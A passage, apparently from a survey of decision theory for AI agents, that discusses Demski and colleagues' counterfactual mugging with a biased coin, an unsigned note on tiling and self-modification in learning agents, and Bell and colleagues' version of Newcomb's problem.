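Demski and colleagues illustrate this with a counterfactual mugging in which the predictor asks for $10 after heads and may pay $100 after tails. The coin has an unknown bias, but you see some practice tosses first. If the predictor considers only what you would do after the tosses you saw, you should use them to estimate the chance of heads, and pay only if it is below 10/11. If the predictor averages over everything you might have seen, you should ignore the tosses and pay. Demski and colleagues would like agents to treat the results of their own calculations the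 same way, but don't yet have a theory for doing this.

An unsigned online note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, tries to weaken the third assumption for agents that learn. It argues that if the agent's estimate of its later choice is wrong by some amount, modifying itself can look better by at most that amount. As the agent learns, the average error shrinks towards zero. To be sure of reaching the best result, the agent has to keep trying every combination of acts, though less and less often. The note also assumes each combination has a fixed average reward. That isn't true in Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, where the reward for taking one box depends on how likely the agent was to take it.
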